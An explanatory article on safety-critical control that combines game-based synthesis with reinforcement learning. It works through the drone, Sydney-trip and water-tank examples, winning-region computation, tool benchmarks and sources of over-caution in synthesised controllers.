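# Game-based synthesis and reinforcement learning for safety-critical control

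## Two ways to design a controller that must not fail

A controller is a device or program that repeatedly reads the condition of a machine and decides what the machine does next. A cruise controller reads the distance to the car in front and sets the acceleration. A railway signalling system reads the positions of the trains and sets lights and points. Control is safety-critical when a wrong decision can injure people or destroy equipment, and engineers want more than good test results for such controllers.

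There are two broad ways for a computer to design a controller that must not fail. In *synthesis*, an algorithm computes the controller from a model of its surroundings and a formal specification, a mathematically exact statement of what the controller must achieve. The algorithm treats the surroundings as an opponent in a game, so the result comes with a proof that the specification holds whatever the opponent does within the model. Controllers built this way are often overly cautious. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for them, and gradually shifts towards the actions that score well. It adapts to the conditions it usually encounters, but it comes with no such proof, least of all while it is still learning. Since about 2015, researchers have been combining the two approaches.

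### The control loop

Both methods assume the same loop. The controller observes the current *state*, such as the positions and speeds of two cars, and chooses an *action*. The *environment*, meaning everything the controller does not decide, then responds. It includes other vehicles, wind, people, and faults in the machine's own sensors. The action and response together produce the next state, and the loop repeats. The resulting sequence of states is called a *run*.

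Because the control loop runs so often, small risks add up. If a car's controller makes ten decisions a second, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal error, it will make such an error about once in every 28 hours of driving. Good average performance is therefore a poor goal for a safety-critical controller, and much of the theory concerns the worst run instead of the typical one.

A controller that learns must be safe both during training and in use. During training it must try actions whose consequences it does not know, so if it trains on real drones, it will crash some of them. After training, it only repeats what worked best. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey article in the *Communications of the ACM*, states that plain reinforcement learning does not guarantee safety in either phase. Designers can subtract points for every crash to discourage crashing, but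 even a fully trained controller may still choose an unsafe action. Training in a simulator avoids real damage during learning but does not guarantee safety in use. A synthesised controller has no training phase, so it only has to be safe in use.

### One drone, two models

The survey's running example is a delivery drone that flies over a grid of cells, some of which contain buildings. Its controller can steer north, east, south or west. A south-westerly wind sometimes pushes the drone north-east instead of in the direction it was heading.

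Reinforcement learning normally uses a model called a *Markov decision process* (MDP). It has states, actions available in each state, and fixed probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. In cell 4A, just west of a building, the action "north" takes the drone to the free cell 4B with probability p and into the building at 5B with probability 1 − p. A *reward* is a number assigned to each step, such as a large positive number for delivering the package or a large negative one for a crash. A *policy* is a rule that gives the controller's action in each situation, and the usual aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. Because runs can go on forever, the total is commonly discounted to R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1 and makes early rewards count more than late ones.

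That aim does not rule out a crash. If p is 0.95, flying north from 4A hits the building one time in twenty, and a policy may still do it when the route saves enough time. Something similar happened in one of the survey's demonstrations, where the wind displaced the drone with a probability of 5 per cent. The unrestricted learner settled on the shortest and narrowest path, between the buildings, at a relatively high risk of collision.

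The same grid can also be modelled as a *two-player game*. The controller picks a direction, such as "north", and an opponent then picks whether the wind lets the drone go north or pushes it north-east. The model includes the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. From 4A, the opponent can answer "north" by pushing the drone into 5B, and "east" always ends in a building, so a controller that must never crash has to avoid 4A. Raising p from 0.95 to 0.999999 makes a reckless move nearly harmless in the MDP, but the game stays the same until p reaches 1 and the gust becomes impossible.

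Wen, Ehlers and Topcu (2015) define such a game formally in *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints*. The controller moves in some states and the environment moves in the others. Each player has its own actions, a transition function gives the state that follows each action, and a winning condition determines which runs are won and which are lost. In games, the controller's rule is called a *strategy* instead of a policy, and it may use a finite memory of what has happened so far. A strategy wins if every run that can occur under it is won, however improbable the run. A specification is *realizable* if a winning strategy exists.

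A game is the natural model when nobody has the data to estimate probabilities, or when the other side might be hostile. But a game does not represent how likely a gust is, so the controller must guard against rare and common gusts alike. Sometimes no strategy wins. For example, a drone may be unable to rule out a collision with another aircraft that flies erratically enough.

### What "always" and "eventually" demand

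A formal specification needs a language in which words such as "always" have one exact meaning. *Linear temporal logic* (LTL) is the usual choice. The drone's task could be written

□¬crash ∧ ◇delivered

which one reads aloud as "always not crash, and eventually delivered". The square means "at every step from now on" and the diamond "at some step, now or later". Both derive from a more basic operator, *until*, written U: the formula a U b holds if b becomes true at some step and a is true at every step before it. So ◇b is shorthand for "true U b", and □a for "it is not the case that eventually not a". A further operator, ○, means "at the next step".

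The two halves of the formula are different kinds of property. "Always not crash" is a *safety property*, a requirement that something bad never happens. Any run that violates it does so after finitely many steps, and nothing later can undo the violation. "Eventually delivered" is a *liveness property*, a requirement that something good happens at some point. No finite run can violate it, because the package could still arrive later.

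Everyday usage is a poor guide to whether a property is a safety property or a liveness property. Adding a deadline to a liveness property turns it into a safety property. For example, "Deliver the package within 30 minutes" is a safety property, even though it describes a good outcome, because a violation can be observed as soon as the 30 minutes pass without a delivery.

The distinction matters in practice when the controller also earns rewards. Wen and colleagues give an example with two states. In the first, the controller earns 10 points per step and can stay or leave for the second, where it earns nothing. The specification requires it to reach the second state eventually. A controller that leaves after 100 steps satisfies the specification, but one that leaves after 101 also does and earns more. Since waiting another step always earns more, there is no best controller, and the limit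 of ever-longer waits is a controller that never leaves, which violates the specification. A learner that maximises reward can drift towards this behaviour even though no single step is wrong.

Safety properties alone, by contrast, do not require a controller to perform its task. For example, a drone that never takes off satisfies "always not crash". Useful specifications therefore add a deadline or a liveness property, or rely on a reward to encourage the controller to do the task.

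### Where the two methods came from

Synthesis began in 1957, when the logician Alonzo Church posed the problem at a summer institute at Cornell University. *Optimizing Winning Strategies in Regular Infinite Games* (Thomas, 2008) quotes his request for a way to take a requirement stated in logic and either find a circuit that satisfies it or determine that no such circuit exists. According to Finkbeiner's *Synthesis of Reactive Systems*, Büchi and Landweber gave the first game-based solution in 1969, Amir Pnueli's temporal logic revived interest in the 1980s, and a push for practical algorithms followed in the 2000s. Control engineers independently developed a related idea, supervisory control theory, which Peter Ramadge and Walter Wonham published in 1987. In this theory, a supervisor can forbid some of the events in a plant but cannot force any to occur. Reinforcement learning developed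 separately, and its neural-network versions began to draw wide attention around 2013.

Researchers began combining synthesis with learning around 2015. Wen and colleagues first computed a *permissive strategy*, which allows several actions in a state rather than just one, and then let a learner choose among them to maximise a reward that was not specified in advance. In the same year, *Uppaal Stratego*, by David, Jensen and colleagues, presented a software tool that synthesises a strategy and then optimises it by learning. Other researchers introduced shields, which block unsafe actions while a system runs, also in 2015. The first work on shields for reinforcement learning appeared in 2018.

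### A trip to Sydney

UPPAAL Stratego comes with an example small enough to follow by hand. A traveller in Aalborg, Denmark, wants to be in Sydney within 60 minutes (the geography is fanciful). In the model that UPPAAL publishes, the traveller packs for up to 2 minutes and then chooses among three ways to go:

- The bicycle takes between 42 and 45 minutes, whatever the traffic.
- The car takes up to 20 minutes in easy traffic, which has a probability of 10/11, and up to 140 minutes in heavy traffic, which has a probability of 1/11.
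- The train involves a wait of up to 6 minutes. With probability 10/11 the traveller then boards and rides for up to 35 minutes. With probability 1/11 the train is cancelled, and the traveller can wait for another or go home and choose again.

The tool follows a fixed order, which *SOS* (2019), a paper on compact strategies, also describes. First it turns the model into a game by removing the probabilities and costs. Such a simplified model is called an *abstraction*, and it is sound only if it still allows everything the original could do. This one does, because the step removes no behaviour. Next the tool solves the game to find the safe actions in each state. Finally, it restores the probabilities and lets a learner search for a fast policy, using simulated trips and only the safe actions.

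Solving the game rules out the car, because the trip could take 140 minutes and the opponent will choose that outcome. The bicycle is always safe. The traveller can also safely try the train, as long as they can still be on the bicycle by about minute 15, because a bicycle trip can take 45 minutes. For comparison, UPPAAL also trained a learner with no restriction, which only minimised the travel time.

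| Way of choosing | Mean trip | In Sydney within 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| At random among all options | about 28 minutes | probability about 0.97 |
| Synthesised strategy | about 33 minutes | always |
| Learned, unrestricted | 15.4 minutes | probability about 0.94 |
| Learned inside the synthesised strategy | 22.4 minutes | always |

The unrestricted learner takes the car. If travel times are uniformly distributed between zero and their limits, a hand calculation gives a mean of 15.5 minutes and a 0.95 probability of arriving on time, close to the simulated figures. Heavy traffic is uncommon, and some trips through it still meet the deadline, but about one trip in nineteen is late. The learner restricted to the synthesised strategy mostly takes the train and occasionally has to go back for the bicycle.

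The two columns rest on different kinds of evidence. Each mean is an estimate from 500 simulated trips. The car's delays are rare but very long, so under the same assumption about travel times, its mean has a margin of error of about two minutes either way. "Always" comes from solving the game and covers every run the model allows, including those no simulation produced. For the last row, UPPAAL reports only a simulated probability above 0.99, with no late trip found, and in 2015 it could not directly verify a learned strategy. As David and colleagues explain, the guarantee also covers the learned strategy because the learner can choose only actions that the synthesised strategy already allows.

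That argument works only because "within 60 minutes" is a safety property. In the two-state example of Wen and colleagues, "stay" and "leave" are each harmless at any step, but a learner that can choose either one every time could stay forever. The proof also applies only to the model, so if roadworks that the model omits can stretch the bicycle trip to 70 minutes, the strategy no longer guarantees the 60-minute limit.

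### Two costs of safety

The 17.6-minute difference between the 33-minute and 15.4-minute trips has two parts with different causes, so it does not show that safety alone more than doubles the length of the trip.

Learning achieves the first part of the drop, from 33 to 22.4 minutes, by optimising among safe choices, so it adds no risk. The synthesised strategy leaves several actions open, and David and colleagues note that the tool picks among them uniformly at random to measure the strategy's average. The simulated traveller therefore often cycles when catching a train would have been just as safe.

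The second part, the 7 minutes from 22.4 down to 15.4, is the difference between taking the train and taking the car. Learning cannot recover it as long as the deadline must be met in every case. Whether the guarantee is worth the extra 7 minutes depends on what being late means. A one-in-nineteen chance of being late is reasonable for a dinner appointment, but not if "late" stands for a collision.

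The proportions vary a great deal with the problem. An earlier version of the trip in UPPAAL's *Examples* had a deadline of 50 time units instead of 60. To meet it, the traveller has to be on the bicycle by about minute 5. The wait for a train can last 6 minutes, so cycling is the way to be sure of arriving on time. Learning inside the synthesised strategy gained almost nothing, and nearly all of the loss came from requiring certainty.

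An abstract example from 2014 gives the opposite result, with costs calculated exactly instead of estimated. *On Time with Minimal Expected Cost!*, by David, Jensen and colleagues, considers a process whose first step takes a random time between 0 and 100 units. The controller then picks one of three ways to finish, and the whole process must end within 210 units. The lowest-cost way can take 140 units, so it is safe only if the first step took at most 70. The next can take 120 and is safe up to 90. The highest-cost way takes at most 100 and is always safe. The synthesis tool, which stops at the first winning strategy it finds, always picks the highest-cost way, for an expected cost of 380. Picking the lowest-cost way that is still safe reduces the expected cost to 204, and with no deadline it would be 160. So of the 220 units of extra cost, 176 come from not optimising and only 44 from guaranteeing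 the deadline.

The same two steps work for railways and cruise control. In *Safe and Time-Optimal Control for Railway Games*, Karra, Larsen and colleagues synthesise the most permissive strategy for lights and points that rules out train collisions, then use learning to find a fast strategy within it. In UPPAAL's cruise-control example, the opponent is the driver of the car in front, who may brake or accelerate once a second, and the controller must keep the distance above 5. When the controlled car chose its accelerations at random, the distance fell to 5 or less within 100 seconds in about 85 per cent of simulated runs. The synthesised strategy prevents this, but it also lets the car stand still or drive backwards, and the mean distance under it was 138. Learning which of the safe actions to take reduced the mean to 24.

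## Synthesising a controller by solving a game

UPPAAL Stratego kept its traveller out of the car because it had solved a game and found that the car could lose. The same procedure works for any finite model. In order, the steps are:

1. Choose what the controller observes and which actions it has.
2. Write the requirement as a formula.
3. Translate the formula into an *automaton*, a machine with finitely many states that reads a run step by step and detects any violation.
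4. Build an abstraction of the environment.
5. Combine the automaton and the abstraction into a single game, the *product game*.
6. Solve the game by finding the *winning region*, the set of states from which the controller can stay safe whatever the environment does.
7. Extract a strategy from the winning region.

Programs carry out steps 3, 5, 6 and 7. People usually do the rest, and the later steps do not correct their mistakes.

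*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applies the procedure to a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres. Once a second, the controller sets an inlet valve to open or closed. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and users draw off 0 to 1 litre a second whether the valve is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and to limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

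### From a requirement to a game

The controller has to observe enough to tell safe situations from dangerous ones. For the tank, it must observe the water level and the valve's recent settings. The heater's energy use also depends on the water level, in a way nobody knows in advance, but it doesn't affect overflow, so leaving it out of the model makes the game smaller without affecting safety.

Some controllers cannot observe everything that matters, so they have to remember past observations and work out which states they might be in. *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (2026) presents a tool, Verena, that first determines what the controller should remember and then solves an ordinary game played over those memories. Verena solved problems in drone control, robot navigation and lander descent, but scaling it up remains future work.

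The tank's requirement in linear temporal logic is

□(level > 0) ∧ □(level < 100)
∧ □((open ∧ ○closed) → (○○closed ∧ ○○○closed))
∧ □((closed ∧ ○open) → (○○open ∧ ○○○open))

where the arrow means "if … then". The second line covers a valve that is open now and closed at the next step. It must also be closed at the two steps after that, which makes three seconds in all. The third line is the same rule for opening. All the parts are safety properties.

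LTL treats "level < 100" as a single statement that is either true or false, and does no arithmetic with it. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024) handles formulas that compare numbers. In its example, if the input x is below 10, the next output y must be above 9, and if x is 10 or more, the current y must be at most x. One winning strategy is to output 10 every time. The method replaces each comparison with a true-or-false variable, adds a formula for the combinations of values that are arithmetically possible, and passes the result to an ordinary synthesis tool.

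The automaton for the tank tracks whether the valve is open or closed and how many more seconds it must stay that way (two, one or zero), which gives six situations. If the controller switches the valve too early or the level leaves the permitted range, the automaton enters an error state.

Alshiekh and colleagues write the abstraction as a second automaton, which accepts every sequence of observations and actions the real process can produce. When the valve is open, it adds at least 1 litre a second and users take at most 1, so the level cannot fall. It can rise by at most 2 litres a second. When the valve is closed, the level falls by between 0 and 1 litre a second. The automaton can be finite even though the exact water level can take infinitely many values.

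For systems with several continuous quantities, a program has to build the abstraction. *Incremental Data-Driven Policy Synthesis via Game Abstractions* (2025) describes the usual method. The program divides the space into regions and treats each as one state. For each region and action, it computes a set containing every point the system might reach, then adds a transition to every region that set touches, even at a corner. *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) examines the trade-off between the time spent computing these transitions and how much one can prove with the finished abstraction.

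A state of the product game pairs a state of the automaton with a state of the abstraction. Each second, the controller reads the level and sets the valve, and the environment then determines how far the level moves. Alshiekh and colleagues count 602 states for the tank. Six valve situations times a hundred one-litre bands would account for 600 of them. The other two are an error state, where the controller has lost, and what they call a paradise state, where it has won for good.

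### Working backwards from the unsafe states

A car heading for a cliff has to brake before it reaches the point where it is still on solid ground but can no longer stop. A controller that only checks whether its next step is safe would drive past that point. The solving algorithm finds all such points by working backwards from the edge.

Let U be the set of unsafe states, and let δ(s, a, e) be the state that follows s when the controller takes action a and the environment answers with move e. The algorithm computes a growing series of sets:

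D₀ = U

Dₖ₊₁ = Dₖ ∪ { s : for every action a there is a move e with δ(s, a, e) in Dₖ }

In words, a state joins the set if the environment can answer each of the controller's actions with a move into the set. The algorithm repeats this until it reaches a *fixpoint*, a set that another round leaves unchanged. It always reaches one in a finite game, because each round except the last adds at least one state. We call the final set D and the set of all other states W.

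From any state in W, the controller can stay in W forever. The last round added no state in W to D, so in each of these states the controller has at least one action that avoids D whatever the environment does. If it takes that action, the next state is also in W. By induction, a controller that always chooses such an action never leaves W. Since D contains all the unsafe states, the run never reaches one.

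The algorithm also adds only losing states to D. If it added a state in round k, the environment can respond to any action there by moving to a state added earlier, so it can force the run into an unsafe state within k steps. No strategy is safe from a state in D, so W is exactly the winning region. The specification is realizable if the starting state lies in W.

To extract a strategy, the program lists, for each state in W, every action whose possible outcomes are all in W. These lists form the most permissive safe strategy, from which a designer can pick one action per state or leave the choice to a learner. The choice depends only on the current state of the game, which already includes any memory the controller needs, such as how long the valve must stay put.

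A smaller set than W can be enough. Neider and Markgraf (2019), in *Learning-Based Synthesis of Safety Controllers*, define a *winning set* by four conditions:

- It contains every starting state.
- It contains only safe states.
- Wherever the controller moves, at least one move stays inside the set.
- Wherever the environment moves, every move stays inside the set.

In one example, a robot on an endless line moves one unit left or right per turn and must never go below position 0. The controller chooses the move when the robot is between 0 and 1, between 2 and 3, and so on, and the environment chooses in the intervals between these. The winning region is the whole line from 0 upwards, but the stretch from 0 to 3 is already a winning set. When the robot is between 1 and 2, the environment can only move it into one of the neighbouring intervals, and the controller can move it back from either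 one.

This matters for games with infinitely many states, where no program can list all the states and the backward computation may never finish. In Neider and Markgraf's method, a learning algorithm guesses a set and a checker tests it against the four conditions. If a condition fails, the checker returns a counterexample and the learner guesses again. In the robot example, the guesses are the empty set, the whole line, 0 to 1, 0 to 2 and finally 0 to 3. Any set that passes all four tests gives a safe controller, however the learner arrived at it.

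### The tank, round by round

The tank is small enough to solve by hand if the level is in whole litres. The unsafe levels are 0 and below, and 100 and above. Switching the valve too early also breaks the specification, so while the valve is locked in its setting, the controller has only one legal action. The rounds then add these states:

| Round | Valve locked closed | Valve locked open |
|---|---|---|
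| 1 | Level 1, with 1 or 2 seconds to go | Level 98 or 99, with 1 or 2 seconds to go |
| 2 | Level 2, with 2 seconds to go | Level 96 or 97, with 2 seconds to go |
| 3 | None | None |

At level 1 with the valve locked closed, for example, users may draw off the last litre during the next second. At level 2 with two seconds to go, they may lower the tank to level 1 with one second to go, a combination the first round already added. The third round adds nothing, so the computation stops. Besides the unsafe combinations, only nine are losing, which fits Alshiekh and colleagues' remark that most of the game's states are winning.

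Opening the valve commits the controller to three seconds of inflow. In the worst case, 2 litres flow in each second and nobody draws any water, so the level rises by 6 litres. The controller may therefore open the valve only at 93 litres or less, because from 94 the level could reach 100. Closing the valve commits the controller to three seconds without inflow, in which users can take 3 litres. It may therefore close the valve only at 4 litres or more, because from 3 the level could fall to 0.

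These limits apply only to switching. A valve that has been open for three seconds can stay open while the level is at most 97 litres, because the controller can still close it a second later, at 99 litres. A closed valve can stay closed down to 2 litres. At 1 litre it has to open, and it then stays open until the level is back to at least 4 litres.

Closing the valve at 3 litres would often do no harm, since users may take little water in the next three seconds. But the game doesn't account for how likely heavy use is, just as it didn't account for how likely gusts were in the drone example.

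### Runs that break the model

The paradise state covers the case where the real tank does something the abstraction rules out, such as losing 5 litres in a second through a burst pipe. Alshiekh and colleagues count a state of the game as safe if the specification still holds or the environment has already broken the abstraction. The controller therefore wins any run in which the environment breaks the abstraction first, even if the tank then runs dry.

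This rule is necessary because without it the opponent could win by emptying the tank in one second, and no strategy would be safe. The controller only has to work in environments that fit the model.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the specification can fail only after the abstraction has failed, so their proof does not cover what happens after a pipe bursts. The game then enters a "paradise" state in which every action counts as winning, and the computed strategy no longer forbids anything, just when the tank is in most trouble. A designer can treat entry into this state as an alarm, because it shows that the model was wrong, and can add a fallback such as shutting the inlet and calling an operator.

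Designers can also write assumptions about the environment into the formula. In the widely used GR(1) form, the controller must meet its guarantees only if the environment satisfies these assumptions.

### What solving costs

Solving a finite safety game takes time proportional to the size of its graph, because the program processes each transition once. When the program adds a state to D, it removes every action that has a transition into that state. If this leaves another state with no actions, the program adds that state to D too.

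However, the graph can be enormous. If each drone can be in any of 100 cells, one drone gives 100 states, two give 10,000 and three give a million. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (2026), which deals with robots, finds that the size of the abstraction is the main limit, particularly when the environment contains several moving agents. It suggests storing the graph as a decision diagram, a compressed form that represents many similar states at once.

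Building the abstraction can also take far longer than solving it. In *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2025), the abstraction for a car-parking problem had only 144 states, but it took about 72 minutes to build and less than a second to solve. In the *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025), computing the transitions for a building-heating problem with 1,225 states took about 9 seconds, and finding the controller took 0.2 seconds. Both models include probabilities, so they are not pure games, but building them involves similar work.

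The formula can also make the game large. Pnueli and Rosner showed in 1989 that synthesis for full LTL is *2-EXPTIME-complete*. In the worst case, the running time grows doubly exponentially with the length n of the formula, roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ. This is about 4 billion at n = 5 and about 18 billion billion at n = 6. No algorithm can avoid this growth for every formula, but many useful formulas are far from the worst case. The tank's formula is fairly long, yet its automaton has to track only six valve situations.

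Liveness properties also change the kind of game. The usual translation gives a *parity automaton*, which labels its states with whole numbers and accepts a run if, for example, the highest number that keeps recurring is even. Solving the resulting parity game is harder than solving a safety game, and there may be no most permissive strategy. *SemML* (2025), which presents a synthesis tool of that name, gives an example with two states. From each, the controller can go to the goal or to the other state. It can move to the other state and then go to the goal, but a strategy that allows the move in both directions would also let it go back and forth forever. This is the same problem as in the two-state example of Wen and colleagues, and it explains why so much work on safe learning deals only with safety properties.

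### How large a problem today's tools can solve

The main public comparison of synthesis tools is SYNTCOMP, an annual competition. It counts how many specifications a tool solves within a time limit, not how many states the games have. In 2025, ltlsynt won by solving 1,297 of 1,586 specifications, two more than SemML. This ranking is weak evidence of which tool is better, since *Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis* (2026), a paper about ltlsynt, attributes the win to a technical defect in SemML.

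Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop (2026), in *SemML 2.0*, ran their new version and its rivals on 1,585 specifications from the same competition, with 30 minutes for each. They counted how often each tool could decide whether a winning strategy exists, and how often it could also produce the solution as a finite-state machine or as a circuit:

| Tool | Decided | Machine produced | Circuit produced |
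|---|---|---|---|
| SemML 2.0 | 1,412 | 1,391 | 1,375 |
| Strix | 1,346 | 1,314 | 1,330 |
| ltlsynt | 1,319 | 1,204 | 1,213 |

These totals make the tools look more alike than they are. Every tool solved the same 924 specifications in under 10 seconds, and none solved another 128, so only the remaining few hundred distinguish the tools. Many of the specifications belong to families that vary in size, such as by the number of clients that share a resource. According to *SemML*, raising that number by one often more than doubles the state space, so a tool solves the small members of a family in seconds, a few larger ones more slowly, and the rest not at all.

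SemML gets further by building only part of the game. It alternates between adding states and checking whether the part built so far is enough to determine who wins. It uses a machine-learning model to help choose which states to add next. A bad choice wastes time but cannot produce a wrong controller, because an ordinary game solver still has to find a winning strategy.

Figures for the size of individual games are scattered. *SemML* reports that even fairly simple formulas produce games with thousands of states, and it was tested on formulas whose automata have more than 20,000. For physical systems, *Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems* (2026) computes safety controllers on a grid of 280 by 60, or 16,800 states, with 10 possible inputs. It also computes a second abstraction that is deliberately too optimistic. The true safe region lies between the two results, so the gap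 between them indicates how much of that region the first, cautious abstraction misses.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2020 paper on probabilistic shields for a much larger figure, environments with billions of states. It also cites that paper for reducing models to the features that matter for safety, so the figure is not evidence that anyone can solve an arbitrary game of that size.

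Language models now compete with the game solvers. In *Natural Synthesis* (2026), a reasoning model reads the specification and writes a circuit in Verilog, a hardware description language. If it concludes that no controller can win, it writes a winning strategy for the environment instead. A *model checker*, which examines every possible run of a finished design, then either proves the circuit correct or returns a run that violates the specification, in which case the language model tries again. GPT-5.5 solved 1,392 of the 1,586 specifications at the first attempt and 1,467 after two rounds of corrections. It solved only 123 when it answered without reasoning first.

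That is 170 more than the 2025 winner, but the comparison leaves out SemML 2.0, which produced machines for 1,391 specifications in its developers' own tests. Including it reduces the lead over the best game solver to about 76, though the two tools ran on different hardware with different limits. The method doesn't solve a game or build a winning region, so the guarantee that its circuits are correct comes from a checker that verifies them afterwards. For a single controller, this guarantee is as good as one from solving the game. But the method doesn't produce the full list of safe actions, so a designer who wants to let a learner choose among them still needs the game.

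### What "correct by construction" covers

Engineers call a synthesised controller *correct by construction*, meaning that every run the model allows under this controller satisfies the formula. To conclude that the real machine is safe, they must also know that the formula expresses what people want, that the model allows everything the environment can do, that the controller receives true observations, and that the software runs as computed. Křetínský and colleagues built their own model checker to test SemML's output, a sensible precaution for a tool with so many optimisations.

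The formula can be wrong or incomplete. The tank's formula does not mention temperature, so a controller can satisfy it and still deliver cold water. Translating a requirement into logic is also hard. In a short version of *Natural Synthesis*, Schmitt, Cosler and colleagues report a test with 57 specifications written both in English and as formulas. Given the formulas, reasoning models produced correct circuits for up to 38 of them. Given the English, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced correct circuits for 31 when it worked directly and 30 when it first wrote its own formula. If that formula misstates the requirement, a later proof does not reveal the mistake, because it only checks the circuit against the formula.

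The proof can be valid even if the model is wrong. Suppose the inlet can actually deliver 3 litres a second. If the controller opens the valve at 93 litres, the tank may then reach 102 litres and flood the floor. The computation would not have shown that the correct limit was 90 litres.

Sensor errors can cause the same problem. If the gauge reads 2 litres too low, a reading of 93 means the true level is 95, and adding six litres brings it to 101. The survey on shields describes a harder case, in which a shield can keep a drone out of every state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system recognises an object correctly.

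A designer who knows about such an error can add it to the model. If the gauge could be off by 2 litres in either direction, the controller may open the valve only at a reading of 91 or less and close it only at a reading of 6 or more. The proof then also covers the faulty gauge, but the controller has to keep the larger margins even when the gauge is exact.

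## Why synthesised controllers are over-cautious and how to relax them

*Over-caution* is the performance a controller loses by guarding against behaviour that is impossible or very rare in its real environment. The tank's extra margins for a faulty gauge are a mild case. In severe cases, the synthesis tool reports that no controller exists for a task that an engineer could program by hand.

*Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (Krishna, Mallik and Suman, 2026) gives the example of a vacuum-cleaning robot that must keep returning to every room of a flat, provided that every door keeps opening from time to time. The game treats the doors as the opponent, so a door may open while the robot is far away and close as soon as the robot tries to pass. The door then opens infinitely often, as the assumption requires, but the robot never gets through. No strategy wins against such doors, although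 real doors do not respond to the robot's movements in this way.

The second example comes from *Adapting to the Behavior of Environments with Bounded Memory* (Raju, Ehlers and Topcu, 2021). A robot shares a workspace with a person whose intentions are unknown. The robot must never collide with the person, and to recharge it must stay at one of three charging stations for two steps in a row. The person can always step into the robot's lane and force it to back away, so the tool correctly reports that no controller exists. An engineer would instead write a controller that recharges the robot whenever the person stays clear for long enough.

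### Four sources of over-caution

The right remedy depends on which simplification in the model causes the over-caution. In both examples, the model assumes an opponent that reacts to what the robot is doing and always blocks it. A designer can check for this by looking at the *counterstrategy*, the environment's winning strategy, which a solver can compute when the controller has none. If the counterstrategy needs doors that respond to the robot's movements, the model allows behaviour that cannot occur in the building.

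Sometimes a controller is over-cautious because the model omits how rare an event is, even though the environment is not malicious. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, imagine a flight-control system that can guarantee its timing only if fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. It could handle far more unless they all signalled an emergency at the same moment. The game has to allow for that possibility, so an event that may never occur sets the system's capacity. To measure the lost performance, a designer can add estimated probabilities to the model and calculate how much better a controller would do on average without the guarantee, as in the example of the train and the car on the trip to Sydney.

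A coarse abstraction causes a different kind of loss. Suppose the model of the tank groups the water level into bands of five litres, and the controller opens the valve for the minimum of three seconds. From the band 85–89, the level can reach 91 after one second, which is in the band 90–94. The model keeps only the band, so it must allow for a level of 94, which could rise to 96 a second later, in the band 95–99. It must then allow for 99, which could rise to 101 in the last second. The controller therefore cannot open the valve above 84 litres, although the true limit is 93. The rounding errors add up at each step, and a finer grid reduces them. If the winning region grows when the designer refines the grid, the coarse abstraction was making the controller over-cautious.

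Models of people are harder to refine in this way. In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) extract a small model of a driver from a psychological simulation of how people perceive, decide and act. In their car-following study, the model has 13 states and 52 transitions. If no strategy wins against the modelled driver, the designer either refines the model or gives the automation more actions, such as emergency braking. However, a model learned from a finite number of simulated drives can omit things that drivers do, so it is not a sound abstraction, and the guarantee holds only if the driver behaves as modelled. Hajnorouzi and colleagues have not yet applied the full refinement loop in a case study.

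The last source of over-caution is that the controller does not optimise among safe choices, as with the cruise controller that stayed far behind the car in front. This is the easiest source to remove, because choosing the best of the winning strategies needs no further assumption about the environment. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* optimises for both the robot's running costs and the user's preferences about how to do the task. Its algorithm computes all the optimal trade-offs between the two, and each resulting strategy still completes the task against an adversarial environment.

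### The case for assuming the worst

There is good reason to model the worst case: it needs no probabilities, and the probabilities of rare events take a lot of data to estimate. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that an event occurs less than once in a million trials takes about three million trials in which it does not occur.

A controller optimised for the average also depends on those probabilities being right. *Non-Zero Sum Games for Reactive Synthesis* (2015), a survey of games in which the players' aims are not strictly opposed, notes that an MDP gives no guarantee once the environment departs from its expected behaviour. This can happen because the data were noisy or an improbable event occurred. People also change their behaviour in response to the machine. If drivers learn that an automated car always yields, more of them may cut in, so the old frequencies would no longer apply.

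It therefore makes sense to assume the worst case wherever a violation would be catastrophic and to relax that assumption elsewhere. In the charging example, avoiding the person is a safety property that the robot can enforce on its own by backing away, and the robot needs cooperation only to recharge.

### Assumptions, and two ways to exploit them

The simplest relaxation is to add assumptions about the environment, usually in the GR(1) form, short for "generalised reactivity of rank 1". Its core is a formula of the form

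□◇A₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇Aₘ → □◇G₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇Gₙ

where "□◇" means "again and again, forever". If every assumption A keeps recurring, every guarantee G must keep recurring too. For the vacuum robot, A₁ could be "door 1 is open" and G₁ "the robot is in room 1". Designers can add safety properties on both sides. According to *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (2019), by Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, a solver needs time quadratic in the size of the game, which is far better than the doubly exponential cost of full LTL.

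The robot's specification already assumes that the doors keep opening, but this is too weak. If it also assumed that an open door stays open while the robot passes through, the robot could win by waiting at each door in turn. Bloem and colleagues describe a method by Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann for computing an assumption that makes an unrealizable specification realizable while restricting the environment as little as possible. The fewest moves to forbid can be found efficiently, but finding the fewest moves that need a fairness condition is NP-hard. However, an assumption chosen to make the problem solvable may not be true. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026) warn in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* that a controller relying on such an assumption can be formally correct and still fail in practice.

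The arrow in the formula causes two further problems. The formula is violated only when the assumptions hold and the guarantees do not, so if an assumption fails, the controller wins whether or not it meets its guarantees. It can also win by making an assumption fail. The vacuum robot, for example, could park beside a door and block it for good. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a football coach who promises a win if no player gets injured, and then injures one.

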